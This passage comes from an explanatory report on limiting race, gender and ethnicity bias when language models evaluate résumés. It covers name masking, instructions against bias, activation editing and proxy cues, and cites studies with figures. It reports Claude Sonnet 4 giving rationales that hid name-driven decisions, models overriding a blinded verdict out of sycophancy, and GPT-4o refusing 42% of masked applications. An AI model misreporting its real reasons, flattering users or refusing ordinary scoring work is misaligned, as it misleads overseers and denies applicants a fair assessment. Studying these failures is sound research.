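The last change could hide a qualification if the job involves Arabic-speaking patients. The fourth also removes useful information, since "a health network" could be a national organisation or a group of five friends. Before masking begins, an employer has to decide which details matter for the job.

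The first two levels achieve little by themselves, because masking "Mariam Haddad" still leaves "Arab American Women's Health Network" in the text. Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models*, when they masked 555 European court cases and had a model rate how privacy-sensitive each text seemed, from 1 to 5. Masking direct identifiers lowered the average rating by 0.34 points, and masking only indirect ones, such as age, nationality and profession, lowered it by 0.23. Masking both lowered it by 1.86, over three times the sum of the separate effects. These ratings measure how sensitive a text seems, not how easily a reader could guess the author's group.

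Walia and colleagues tested how well a statistical model could guess race from clues in 1,445 police reports. The model ranked reports from the same county by how likely the arrested person was to be non-White. With every clue available, it ranked a non-White person's report above a White person's 82% of the time. This fell to 70% without the clues on California's list and to 63% without those on bc2's longer list. Chance is 50%, and the model reached 53% with only basic facts such as the alleged offence. The researchers removed the clues from the model's inputs instead of giving it the masked reports, so these figures apply only if the detector misses nothing.

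### Checking a sample and storing the key

The person who checks the sample should look for two kinds of error, the first of which is a missed cue. Walia and colleagues found that bc2 had missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a White woman and "B/M" for a Black man. Fixing problems like these cut the share of reports with any missed item, including locations, from 30.0% to 6.7%.

Masking tools can also err by damaging the content. Deußer and colleagues used a tool that replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location labels in a question about eclipses. In a medical question about a man and "his wife", the tool inserted the name "Azalea Kahler" where there had been no name.

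A small sample can miss a rare error. If 1% of texts still contain a name, a checker who reads 100 texts has a 37% chance of finding no names (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 texts, the chance falls to about 5%. Walia and colleagues reduced the amount people had to read by having a stronger language model, GPT-5.5, check every report for missed items. People then labelled a random sample, which the researchers used to correct for the model's mistakes.

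Relying on complaints is a poor substitute for systematic checks. California prosecutors' offices flagged incomplete masking in only 0.7% of the reports that bc2 processed in 2025, about a tenth of the rate the systematic check found in the improved version. The gap may be partly because the check was strict and used different reports, but busy readers probably also miss some errors or don't report them.

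Finally, each text gets a random number, because numbers that follow the alphabetical order of surnames would give away part of the name. The key linking numbers to names goes into a separate file. The organisation needs the authors' gender or ethnicity if it wants to measure the gap between groups, but an analyst can add those labels after the evaluator has returned its scores. If someone pastes a whole spreadsheet into the prompt, including a gender column, the evaluator will see the gender even though the text itself is masked.

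### When the detector misses some groups' names more often

Suppose a detector finds 99% of group A's names and 95% of group B's. If each group has 10,000 texts with one name each, 100 of group A's texts and 500 of group B's still contain a name after masking. Five times as many people in group B remain exposed to the name effect, even though the detection rates differ by only four percentage points.

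If an exposed name lowers the score of each of those 500 people by 0.3 points compared with a masked text, group B's average falls by only 0.015 points (500 × 0.3 / 10,000), which a test that compares averages would probably miss. The evaluator is also likely to recognise what the name suggests. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) found that language models could infer self-reported race from names in two US states' voter files with up to 84.7% accuracy.

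Some measured gaps are much larger than four percentage points. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) inserted more than 4,000 names into 32 sentences from customer-service chats and ran three masking tools on them. Google's tool missed 51.2% of first names associated with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, compared with 18.6% of similarly common White names. Amazon's tool missed 38.2% and 25.3%, respectively. Presidio's gap was not statistically significant.

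In a set of names from New York birth records, Google's tool missed 62.8% of Black girls' names and 25.2% of White boys' names. But in another set, Amazon's tool missed Hispanic names most often, and Black names slightly less often than White ones.

The tools missed 42% of ambiguous first names, meaning those that are also words, and 24% of other first names. They also did badly on short names, and the Asian and Pacific Islander names they missed most often included "My", "In", "Do" and "So". But Mansfield and colleagues found that the tools did worse on names from this group than on White and Hispanic names at almost every length, so length doesn't explain the whole gap. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) also describes ambiguity as a systematic problem for name recognisers.

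These miss rates are high partly because most of the tests used first names alone in short messages. With the full names of members of Congress, the three tools missed between 7% and 13% overall, but the gaps remained. Amazon's tool missed 23.0% of the names of Asian and Pacific Islander members, though there were only 16 of them, and 12.1% of those in the group that included White members.

The newer test by Zambare and colleagues suggests that varied training data can fix much of the problem. They trained BERT on notes with typical American names, addresses and phone numbers, and it found 99% of such identifiers. In English notes with identifiers typical of other languages, its recall fell to 83% for French, 80% for Mandarin and Hindi, 77% for Spanish and 75% for Bengali. After training on a mixture of backgrounds, it found more than 99% for all five languages. Even when they left the tested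 language out of the mixture, recall was at least 98%. Differences between men's and women's names were mostly below five percentage points. The language figures include addresses and other identifiers as well as names. All of the data came from a program that generates fake identities, so real names may be harder to find.

Masking names is often simpler for employers than for chat companies, because the application form already states the applicant's name. A program can search the text for that exact name and its parts, however unusual they are. It would still need a detector for nicknames, misspellings and other people's names. It would also need to handle names like Young or Will carefully, because deleting every match would damage sentences that use them as ordinary words.

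### What masking costs in accuracy

Masking can also make a model worse at its task. Deußer and colleagues ran five models on eleven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), once with the original text and once with numbered labels in place of names and other details. The models were old by 2026. The table gives scores on six of the benchmarks for the two models that did best overall.

| Benchmark | What the model does | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
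|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Answers questions from supplied documents | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answers academic and professional exam questions | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.71 → 0.61 |
| MedQA | Answers medical exam questions | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| EQ-Bench | Rates the emotions of characters in a dialogue | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.72 → 0.70 |
| MuSR | Reasons through a long story | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
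| TruthfulQA | Answers questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.74 |

The largest losses came on RGB, where the model often has to find a name or place. Performance on exam questions fell because the tool masked much more than personal names. In one economics question it hid the two exchange rates, so the model could not tell whether the euro had risen. Telling GPT-4o mini that the text was masked made no clear difference.

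On TruthfulQA, four of the five models improved with masking. Deußer and colleagues suspect that familiar names prompt models to repeat false claims they have memorised, and that replacing the names with labels prevents this. If so, masking helped here for the same reason it might help with résumés.

None of the eleven benchmarks involves marking essays or ranking job applicants. EQ-Bench is the closest, because the model reads a passage and returns numerical ratings, and no model's score on it fell by more than 0.02. MuSR resembles reading a reference letter that mentions several people, and scores on it changed by between −0.03 and +0.02. RGB and the exam questions are much less similar to evaluation, since an evaluator doesn't have to name the applicant to judge the application. Masking only the author's identity in a résumé should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly.

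In a student's essay about named people, the masker should hide the student's name but leave the names of the people discussed. If a tool masks every name and changes "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" to "[PERSON A] lost at [PLACE A]", the evaluator can't check the fact.

Removing names can improve the accuracy of embedding models. Manchanda and Shivaswamy wrote a short story in which Alejandro feeds an injured bird. They compared it with the same plot about a man called Jelani, and with a different plot in which Alejandro eats the bird. Thirteen of the 14 models rated the two Alejandro stories as more similar than the two stories with the same plot. The résumé searches that Wilson and Caliskan tested rely on the same kind of similarity.

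Manchanda and Shivaswamy then built ten sets of paragraphs like these, each with a matching plot under new names and a different plot under the old names. Most models picked out the matching plots less often than chance, but did so almost perfectly once the names were removed. Because the researchers designed the paragraphs to make names misleading, the improvement is little evidence of how much removing names helps with ordinary text.

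Their second test is much closer to real evaluation. It used 100 texts, each with 16 machine-written summaries that people had rated from 1 to 5. The embedding models scored each summary by its similarity to the closest of ten human-written ones. After the researchers removed the names of people, places and organisations, 13 of the 14 models ranked the summaries more like the human raters did. One model's correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.33, but the models that started with the highest correlations gained very little, and none exceeded 0.39. Masking names also makes a summary that credits the wrong person look the same as a correct one.

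## Removing identity compared with telling the model to ignore it

Masking takes work, misses some names and can damage the text. It would be easier to leave the text unchanged and tell the model to ignore the applicant's gender and race. Researchers have tested both approaches, and a third that changes how the model processes the text internally.

### An experiment with Japanese résumés

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested both an instruction and masking on the same résumés. They took 60 anonymised American résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. They used each finance résumé as an application for two jobs, finance manager and secretary, and each healthcare résumé as an application for doctor and nurse.

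Hoffstedde and colleagues chose 12 pairs of male and female first names whose final sound and final written character strongly signal gender in Japanese, and gave every applicant the surname Sato. Five models scored each application from 1 to 10 under all 24 names, once with no special instruction, once with an instruction to ignore gender and once with the name masked. This took 43,200 calls in total.

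Without the instruction, applications with women's names scored 0.162 points higher than those with men's names. The models also rated women 0.141 points higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, though women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan.

The instruction was to disregard the name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only the skills, experience and achievements in the work history. The advantage for women's names fell by 0.023 points, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.068 points to a rise of 0.021, and even the largest fall in that range would leave more than half of the advantage. The advantage shrank somewhat in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but grew in Llama 3.3 70B.

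This is decent evidence against one instruction, but a different wording might work better. The main comparison also uses only 2,976 pairs of scores, although the design should produce 7,200, and Hoffstedde and colleagues don't explain the difference.

For the masked condition, OpenAI's Privacy Filter replaced each name with [PRIVATE_PERSON]. It found every name, probably helped by the label "Candidate name" before each one. GPT-4o refused so many of the masked applications that Hoffstedde and colleagues left it out of this comparison. In the other four models, women's names had an advantage of 0.139 points, which masking reduced by 0.135.

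### Why masking had to work in this test

The remaining 0.004 points are random variation, not leftover bias. The male and female versions of each application differed only in the name, so replacing it with [PRIVATE_PERSON] made them identical. As long as the filter finds every name, the name can't affect the scores, whichever model is used.

Scores varied randomly even with the temperature set to zero. Identical masked prompts received different scores in 17% of pairs, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.572 points, more than three times the average name effect.

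The test can't show what happens to applicants whose texts differ, because its imaginary man and woman share the same work history. This sets both P and Q to zero in the sum G = N + P + Q. Real men and women differ in their past jobs, activities and phrasing, and only a test on real groups can measure how an evaluator reacts to those differences after masking.

The experiment did show whether nameless résumés score differently overall, which wasn't certain in advance. Apart from the effect of gender, having a name lowered the score by only 0.004 points. If this figure compares men's résumés with and without names, as is usual in this kind of statistical model, then nameless résumés scored about the same as men's, so masking removed the women's bonus without raising the men's scores.

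GPT-4o unexpectedly refused to evaluate 42% of the masked applications. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute this to a clash between the placeholder and the model's safety filter, but they didn't test another placeholder. Analysing only the other 58% could have been misleading, since the applications GPT-4o refused may differ from those it accepted. GPT-4o also had the strongest preference for women's names, which probably explains why the effect started at 0.139 points in this comparison rather than 0.162.

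A refusal could hurt an applicant far more than a name effect of 0.1 or 0.2 points. If the employer's software treats a missing score as a zero, the applicant loses any chance of an interview. An employer should try the placeholder on a sample of applications and count the refusals before using it on everyone.

### Instructions in more realistic prompts

Earlier studies had found that simple instructions could remove racial and gender bias almost entirely. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected those tests were too simple. They gave models about 110 to 120 real IT résumés with names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

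With a plain prompt, the gaps were mostly below 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. Averaged over the four instructions, the gap in favour of Black candidates in Mistral Small 24B rose from about 2 points to nearly 12. The models also favoured women, usually by a smaller margin.

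No instruction worked best for every model. The table shows how many percentage points more often three commercial models chose to interview Black candidates than White ones when the prompt included the Meta description.

| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that discrimination is illegal | 1.3 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Warning against discrimination in either direction | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10.8 |
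| Request to check for hidden assumptions | 9.6 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Long statement of fairness principles | 8.3 | 9.6 | 11.3 |

An employer who tested the legal reminder on GPT-4o would have thought the problem nearly solved, and would have been badly wrong about Claude.

The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity language from Meta's page, which they had suspected was responsible. The pass mark may explain part of the increase, because it determines which candidates' results a name can change. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the plain prompt and 40% with the Meta description, so the plain prompt may have hidden a bias that the instructions never removed. The two open-weight models that still accepted about 80% of candidates with the Meta description, Gemma-2 27B and Gemma-3 27B, had gaps of 2 and 4 points.

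Reading the model's explanations doesn't reveal the problem either. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Its stated reason for accepting Tamika Williams was that her government IT experience was transferable. Its stated reasons for rejecting Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, included a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

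Telling a model to ignore a name leaves the name in the text, and a poorly chosen instruction can increase the name's effect. Keita and colleagues gave models a full profile but told them to estimate a salary from "the name only". In eight of ten combinations of model and recruiter persona, the gap in favour of men was wider than when the estimate was based on the whole profile. Describing the recruiter as trained in fairness narrowed the gap in some models and widened it in others.

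Correcting for a bias also requires knowing its direction, whereas masking works whatever the direction. The direction can depend on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but recommended lower pay for her. An instruction that made a model more generous to men would reduce the first bias and worsen the second.

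### Distance from a truly blinded answer

Someone who tells a model to ignore gender presumably wants the answer it would give if it didn't know the gender. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) measured how close models come to that answer.

They used 65 scenarios, each with a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a promotion. "Yes" always favoured the person. Each scenario had eight versions, one for every combination of two genders and four races, which makes 520 prompts. A ninth version left out race and gender and called the person "they". They tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight Chinese model.

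Christian and Mazor recorded how strongly each model leaned towards "yes", using the log odds:

**y = ln(probability of yes / probability of no)**

When y is zero, the two answers are equally likely. The distance from the blinded answer is the average absolute difference between y with race and gender included and y with both removed. If the probability of "yes" is 50% when the model is blinded, a distance of 1.34 means that it moves to 79% or 21%.

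| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A question about what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A masked copy of the scenario later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

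Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The worst was the question that asked directly for the blinded answer.

The instructions generally reduced another measure of bias, the average differences between races and genders. However, both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them.

These results are compatible because group bias compares one group's answers with another's, while distance compares everyone's answers with the blinded answer. Suppose the blinded answer to a loan application has log odds of 1.0, which is a 73% chance of "yes".

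| | Woman | Man | Gap between them | Average distance from 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.5 (82%) | 0.5 (62%) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| With an instruction | 4.0 (98%) | 4.0 (98%) | 0 | 3.0 |

In this invented case, the instruction removes the gap but makes the model approve almost everyone. Similarly, in the experiment, Qwen leaned more towards "yes" under all three instructions than it did when blinded, and GPT-4.1 did so when told to ignore race and gender.

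Opposite preferences in different scenarios can also cancel out in a group average, but not in the distance. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 at first favoured men by 0.67. When Christian and Mazor asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's race or gender, it favoured women by 1.95.

The more important measure depends on how an employer uses the scores. If the employer interviews the ten highest-scoring applicants, adding the same amount to every score doesn't change who gets an interview, so the gap matters more. If the employer sets a fixed pass mark, the same addition means more applicants pass.

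The distances probably exaggerate the practical harm. Moving from 99% to 99.99% certainty of "yes" is a distance of 4.6 but doesn't change the decision. The blinded prompts also seem to have contained no instruction about discrimination, so part of the distance may come from the instruction's wording rather than the person's identity.

Still, there is good reason to expect that telling a model to ignore identity will work poorly. The model would have to estimate how much the name or gender had affected its answer and correct for exactly that amount, but it has no record of the answer it would otherwise have given. Christian and Mazor point out that people have the same problem with hindsight, since they are bad at estimating what they would have thought before learning a fact.

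### Why masking needs a fresh conversation

The last row of Christian and Mazor's results covers a test in which the model first saw the full scenario, and the user then asked it to rewrite the text without race or gender. They inserted a correctly masked version as the model's reply, so poor masking can't explain the result. The user then told the model to imagine that it had never seen the original and to judge only the masked text.

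Race and gender no longer had a statistically significant effect on the answers. But the answers were much further from the blinded ones than with no intervention, and GPT-4.1 leaned more towards "yes" while Qwen leaned more towards "no". An employer who uses a language model to mask résumés should therefore send the masked text to the evaluator in a new conversation that does not include the original résumé.

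Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool for removing identity information themselves. With it, a model could send a prompt to a fresh copy of itself, which saw nothing else from the conversation, and read the reply. Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24% when told to ignore race and gender, but they almost never used it when told only not to discriminate.

Their masking was also imperfect. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, but when told to ignore race and gender, it left gendered pronouns in 33% of them, and Qwen did so in 78%. Sometimes a model left out the question, as if the copy could see the rest of the conversation.

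To test whether the models would accept a blinded answer, Christian and Mazor supplied properly masked calls and the copy's replies. Both models "overwhelmingly deferred" to the copy in the race and gender scenarios, though the paper gives no exact rate. Their final answers were closer to the blinded ones than under any other method and no longer significantly favoured any group.

Christian and Mazor do give rates for a related test on sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. The models judged 60 disputes in which the user was one of the parties, and could see the verdict of a copy that hadn't been told which party was the user. Qwen overrode the copy's verdict in 15% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 21%. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict more often when it favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic.

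An employer processing a batch of applications can avoid overrides altogether by using ordinary software to mask each application, send it to the evaluator and record the score. That way, no model that knows the applicant's identity decides the final score. The tool is more useful in a chat, where the user may have revealed the person's identity before asking for a judgement.

### Editing the model's internal representations

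Karvonen and Marks tested a method that leaves the résumé unchanged and alters how the model represents race and gender. A model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates the list at every layer. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts such as gender.

To find the pattern for race, Karvonen and Marks ran the model on short invented scenarios about White and Black people. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, the result is a direction, u, along which the two groups differ. They then changed every activation v as follows:

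**v′ = v − (v·u − b)u**

Here v·u measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If activations for White people average 4 on this scale and those for Black people average 2, the midpoint is 3. Activations at 4.5 and 1.8 would both move to 3, and the rest of each activation would stay the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every token and layer. They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

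With the Meta description in the prompt, the editing cut Mistral's average racial gap from nearly 12 percentage points to less than 1. Across all the models and settings tested, the average gap was usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. These averages combine the four instructions, and the editing did not narrow the gap in every individual case. When asked to check for hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 3.6 points before the editing and 5.4 after it. With so few résumés, some of that may be noise.

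Editing can reduce bias that remains when names are removed. Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés that had no names but listed membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Before editing, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each accepted candidates from the Black colleges about 7.6 percentage points more often. Editing reduced the gap to about 1 point for Mistral and 2 for Gemma-3 12B, now in favour of the mostly White colleges.

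Masking could also delete the college, but an employer may want to know where an applicant studied. The editing keeps that information and tries to remove only what it suggests about race. College names also suggest prestige, so the original gap may not have come entirely from race. But Karvonen and Marks found the direction using texts unrelated to these colleges, and removing it still eliminated most of the gap, which suggests that much of the gap came from race.

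The method made little difference to general ability in most models. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, Mistral lost 0.1 percentage points and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. More worryingly, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate with the Meta description rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't be the whole explanation. Before the editing, the model accepted about 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black ones. Afterwards it accepted about 67% of both, well above the rate for the group it had favoured. The editing closed the gap between groups but also shifted the overall standard, as Christian and Mazor's instructions did.

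Karvonen and Marks tested the editing only on Black and White candidates and on men and women. They note that other researchers' earlier attempt on smaller models removed only about half of the racial bias and didn't carry over well to new prompt formats. Editing also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer could use it on Mistral or Gemma but not on GPT-4o or Claude.

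## Identity cues in content: activities, courses, schools and topics

A résumé with no name, pronouns or address can still mention a netball team, a mosque or a women's college. Name-masking leaves these proxies for gender and religion in place.

Keita and colleagues estimated how much such details matter for 300 of their résumés. They separated the header (name, honorific and pronouns) from descriptions such as "people manager" and "technical lead", then paired men's headers with female-coded descriptions and women's headers with male-coded ones. Where the header had a detectable effect on the estimated salary, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap between men and women. The descriptions accounted for the rest, so masking the header perfectly would still have left roughly two fifths to two thirds of the gap.

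### How weak cues add up

An applicant who plays netball is more likely to be a woman than one who doesn't. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and netball is four times as common among women as among men. The odds that a netball player is a woman are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the applicant also bakes, and baking is three times as common among women, the odds rise to 12 to 1. Volunteering at an animal shelter, if twice as common among women, raises them to 24 to 1, or 96%.

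This multiplication assumes that the cues are independent within each gender. If netball players tend to bake, the baking adds less information. Cues can also conflict. A motorcycling hobby that is three times as common among men would reduce the odds from 24:1 to 8:1, which is still an 89% probability that the person is a woman.

### The Singapore experiment

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make such inferences and whether the same cues affect who gets selected. They collected 100 job descriptions from Singapore, five for each of 20 occupations, and excluded any that required a particular language or ethnicity. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one base résumé for each job. Every résumé had small weaknesses, such as a missing secondary skill, so that its score could rise.

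Tan and colleagues then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to each base résumé. They wrote five versions for each of eight groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women. One version for a Chinese man lists Mandarin, leading the hardware team of a robotics club, repairing electronics as a volunteer and building PCs. One for a Malay woman lists Malay, belonging to Red Crescent Youth, serving meals at youth programmes and, as a hobby, caring for younger siblings. This gave 40 versions of each base résumé and 4,000 variants in total.

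Models could easily tell the groups apart. Tan and colleagues scored the models' guesses with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. Across models, F1 ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and from 0.91 to 0.98 for gender. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's results as the researchers added fields.

| Fields in the added section | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
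| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Language was enough to reveal ethnicity, while the other three fields gradually revealed gender. The results don't show whether deleting languages alone would hide ethnicity, because the researchers always removed languages last and never tested the model on a résumé that omitted Malay but kept volunteering at a mosque. The order also affects how much each field appears to reveal about gender, since hobbies might have revealed as much as activities if they had come first.

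People also recognised the cues. Tan and colleagues asked 32 volunteers, 29 of them Chinese, to judge the candidate's ethnicity from five résumés each. With all four fields visible, the volunteers never mistook one ethnicity for another in 160 judgements, although they couldn't decide in six cases.

### Disparity and deviation

The 18 models chose candidates in two ways. In direct comparisons, a model compared a variant with its base résumé, which had no added section, and picked the better one or declared a tie. It saw each pair in both orders. In the scoring test, a model rated every résumé from 1 to 100, and Tan and colleagues counted how often each group's résumés received the highest score for a given job.

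If the added details were irrelevant, a fair model would give every group a win rate of 50% in direct comparisons, and all the résumés for a job would tie for the top score. Tan and colleagues measured departures from this in two ways. Disparity is the gap between the best and worst groups. Deviation is the distance between the average of all the groups and the ideal, as a fraction of the ideal:

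**deviation = |average win rate − 0.5| / 0.5**

Two invented models show why the difference matters.

| | Average win rate | Disparity | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group wins 70% of comparisons | 70% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Four groups win 60% and four win 40% | 50% | 0.2 | 0 |

Only disparity measures bias between groups. The model in the top row gives a higher score to any résumé with an extra section, but it treats all the groups alike. The model in the bottom row scores some groups clearly higher than others, yet its deviation is zero.

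The real models' averages were:

| Test | Disparity | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 0.065 | 0.201 |
| Direct comparison with an explanation | 0.072 | 0.222 |
| Scoring | 0.063 | 0.702 |
| Scoring with an explanation | 0.072 | 0.759 |

The deviation of 0.702 means that the variants reached the top score only about 30% of the time, but a résumé counts as a failure even if it scores just one point out of 100 below the best one. The disparities of six or seven percentage points are more informative, though chance inflates them a little, because the best of eight groups will always be somewhat ahead of the worst.

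*FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) changed names or activities on publicly available résumés and compared the new scores with the originals. Llama 3.3 70B gave the originals an average of 4.76 and the Asian versions 4.40, which the paper presents as a bias of −0.36. The White versions scored 4.46, however, so most of the drop came from altering the résumé at all, and the gap between the Asian and White versions was 0.06. But GPT-4o showed a sizeable disparity, giving Asian versions 4.44 and every other group between 4.14 and 4.23.

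### Which groups the models preferred

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, Chinese men ranked highest of the eight groups in both tests, with an average rank of 1.32 in direct comparisons and 2.25 in scoring. Chinese and Caucasian groups generally ranked above Malay and Indian ones. Indian candidates came last in direct comparisons, and Malay women came last in scoring.

Gender mattered less than ethnicity. In scoring, men ranked about one place above women of the same ethnicity. In direct comparisons, men ranked above women among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but below them among Malay and Indian candidates.

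The models agreed on this order far more than chance would explain, so the preferences are real, but ranks can make small gaps look large. In occupations with fairly even numbers of men and women, Chinese variants beat the base résumé 64.8% of the time, Caucasian ones 60.8%, Malay ones 59.3% and Indian ones 58.0%. In occupations dominated by one gender, the gap between the highest and lowest ethnic groups was only about 3.5 points.

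Asking models for a two- or three-sentence explanation before the decision didn't reduce the average disparity, which rose slightly in both tests. In direct comparisons, disparity increased in nine models and decreased in nine. In scoring, it increased in ten and decreased in eight. These results are consistent with explanations having no general effect on bias.

### Stereotypes and job-relevant skills

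Tan and colleagues deliberately put stereotypical cues into invented résumés. Most real applicants give fewer and subtler cues. The experiment therefore shows that models can react to such cues, but not how often real applicants lose a job because of them.

The cues may also carry information about ability. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that membership of a robotics club could suggest technical skill. A more serious problem is that seven of the ten Chinese versions include a position of responsibility, such as captain, president or sergeant, compared with three of the ten Caucasian versions, one of the ten Indian versions and none of the Malay ones. A model that scored leadership highly would produce much the same ranking even if ethnicity had no effect on its scores.

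The researchers reply to the general objection that the order of the ethnic groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, which would be surprising if job fit explained everything. This doesn't answer the point about leadership, because leadership is useful in most jobs. Fit also seems to have some influence, since Chinese men ranked first in 15 of the 18 models for mixed occupations but in only four for female-dominated ones.

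Their other reply is stronger. They made résumés that differed from the base version only in a line listing languages, then reran the direct comparisons on four smaller models for 98 of the jobs. The version listing Chinese languages won most often in all four models. The gap between the best and worst languages ranged from 0.8 percentage points in Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 in GPT-5-mini. These résumés no longer mentioned any activities, so leadership can't explain the gaps.

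Even so, language skills can be relevant to a job when the advertisement doesn't ask for them. About three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin could help a nurse or waiter. GPT-5-mini chose the version with Chinese languages over the one with no languages in 89% of comparisons, which suggests that it favors languages in general. A cleaner test would use jobs in which the employee rarely speaks to anyone outside the team.

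### Schools and courses

The name of a school can indicate an applicant's gender, ethnicity or family income as well as the quality of their education. Karvonen and Marks found that some models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges, even when the résumés had no names. A women's college indicates gender even more clearly than a historically Black college indicates ethnicity.

In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) varied the names and schools on résumés. They took 400 pairs of real résumés and job descriptions from 40 occupations and made 80 versions of each. The schools were Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known colleges. Twelve models scored how well each résumé matched the job, from 1 to 10.

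Schools affected scores in more occupations than names did. The share of occupations with an educational bias rose from 20% in Llama 3 to 40% in Llama 3.1. Iso and colleagues conclude that newer models have become fairer about gender and race but retain significant biases about education.

The share of occupations with a bias makes the problem sound larger than it is, because it doesn't show how strong the bias is. On average, Llama 3.1 scored graduates of women's colleges at most about 0.03 points lower than Ivy League graduates, and graduates of historically Black colleges at most about 0.03 points higher. GPT-4o showed almost no effect. Some bias could remain, because larger biases in individual occupations may have cancelled out in these averages and the statistical method reduces small effects to zero. The older Llama 1 favoured graduates of historically Black colleges by as much as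 0.46 points in one set of occupations, but it could barely distinguish suitable applicants from unsuitable ones.

The claim that schools matter more than names is also poorly supported. Many of the names don't match their intended gender. The list of Mexican women's names includes Eugenio and Rodrigo, and the men's list includes Lucía and Blanca. And comparing a women's college with Harvard mixes the effect of gender with that of prestige.

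Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of university prestige by having four smaller models score invented candidates from 0 to 10 in scenarios such as research jobs, scholarships and business loans. Candidates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) scored 0.30 points higher than otherwise identical ones from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. Names had no significant effect, but the researchers used only one English, one Latin American and one Arabic name.

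MIT and Guayaquil differ in country as well as prestige, so another test added a prestigious Mexican university and a little-known American one. A university's prestige raised scores by 0.19 points, and its location in a developed country raised them by 0.13. In the loan scenarios, where the borrower's old university should matter less than the business, prestige still added 0.28 points.

Whether giving weight to a university's prestige counts as bias depends on the decision. A degree from a selective university is some evidence of ability, but it may also reflect family income and good schooling. An employer who asks for a work sample can judge ability more directly, so has less reason to show the evaluator the university's name.

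Researchers have paid much less attention to individual courses. A course in women's health or Tamil literature can suggest a person's gender or ethnicity while also indicating relevant knowledge. Iso and colleagues cite as a warning a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned, which had learned from past hiring and penalised résumés containing the word "women". A tool with that flaw could penalise a résumé for a women's health course as easily as for a women's chess club.

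### Topics in essays

The topic an applicant chooses for an essay can reveal about as much about them as a list of hobbies. Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021), in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, studied about 239,000 essays from nearly 60,000 applicants to the University of California. Each applicant chose four of eight questions. A topic model, which groups words that often appear together, sorted the content into 70 topics.

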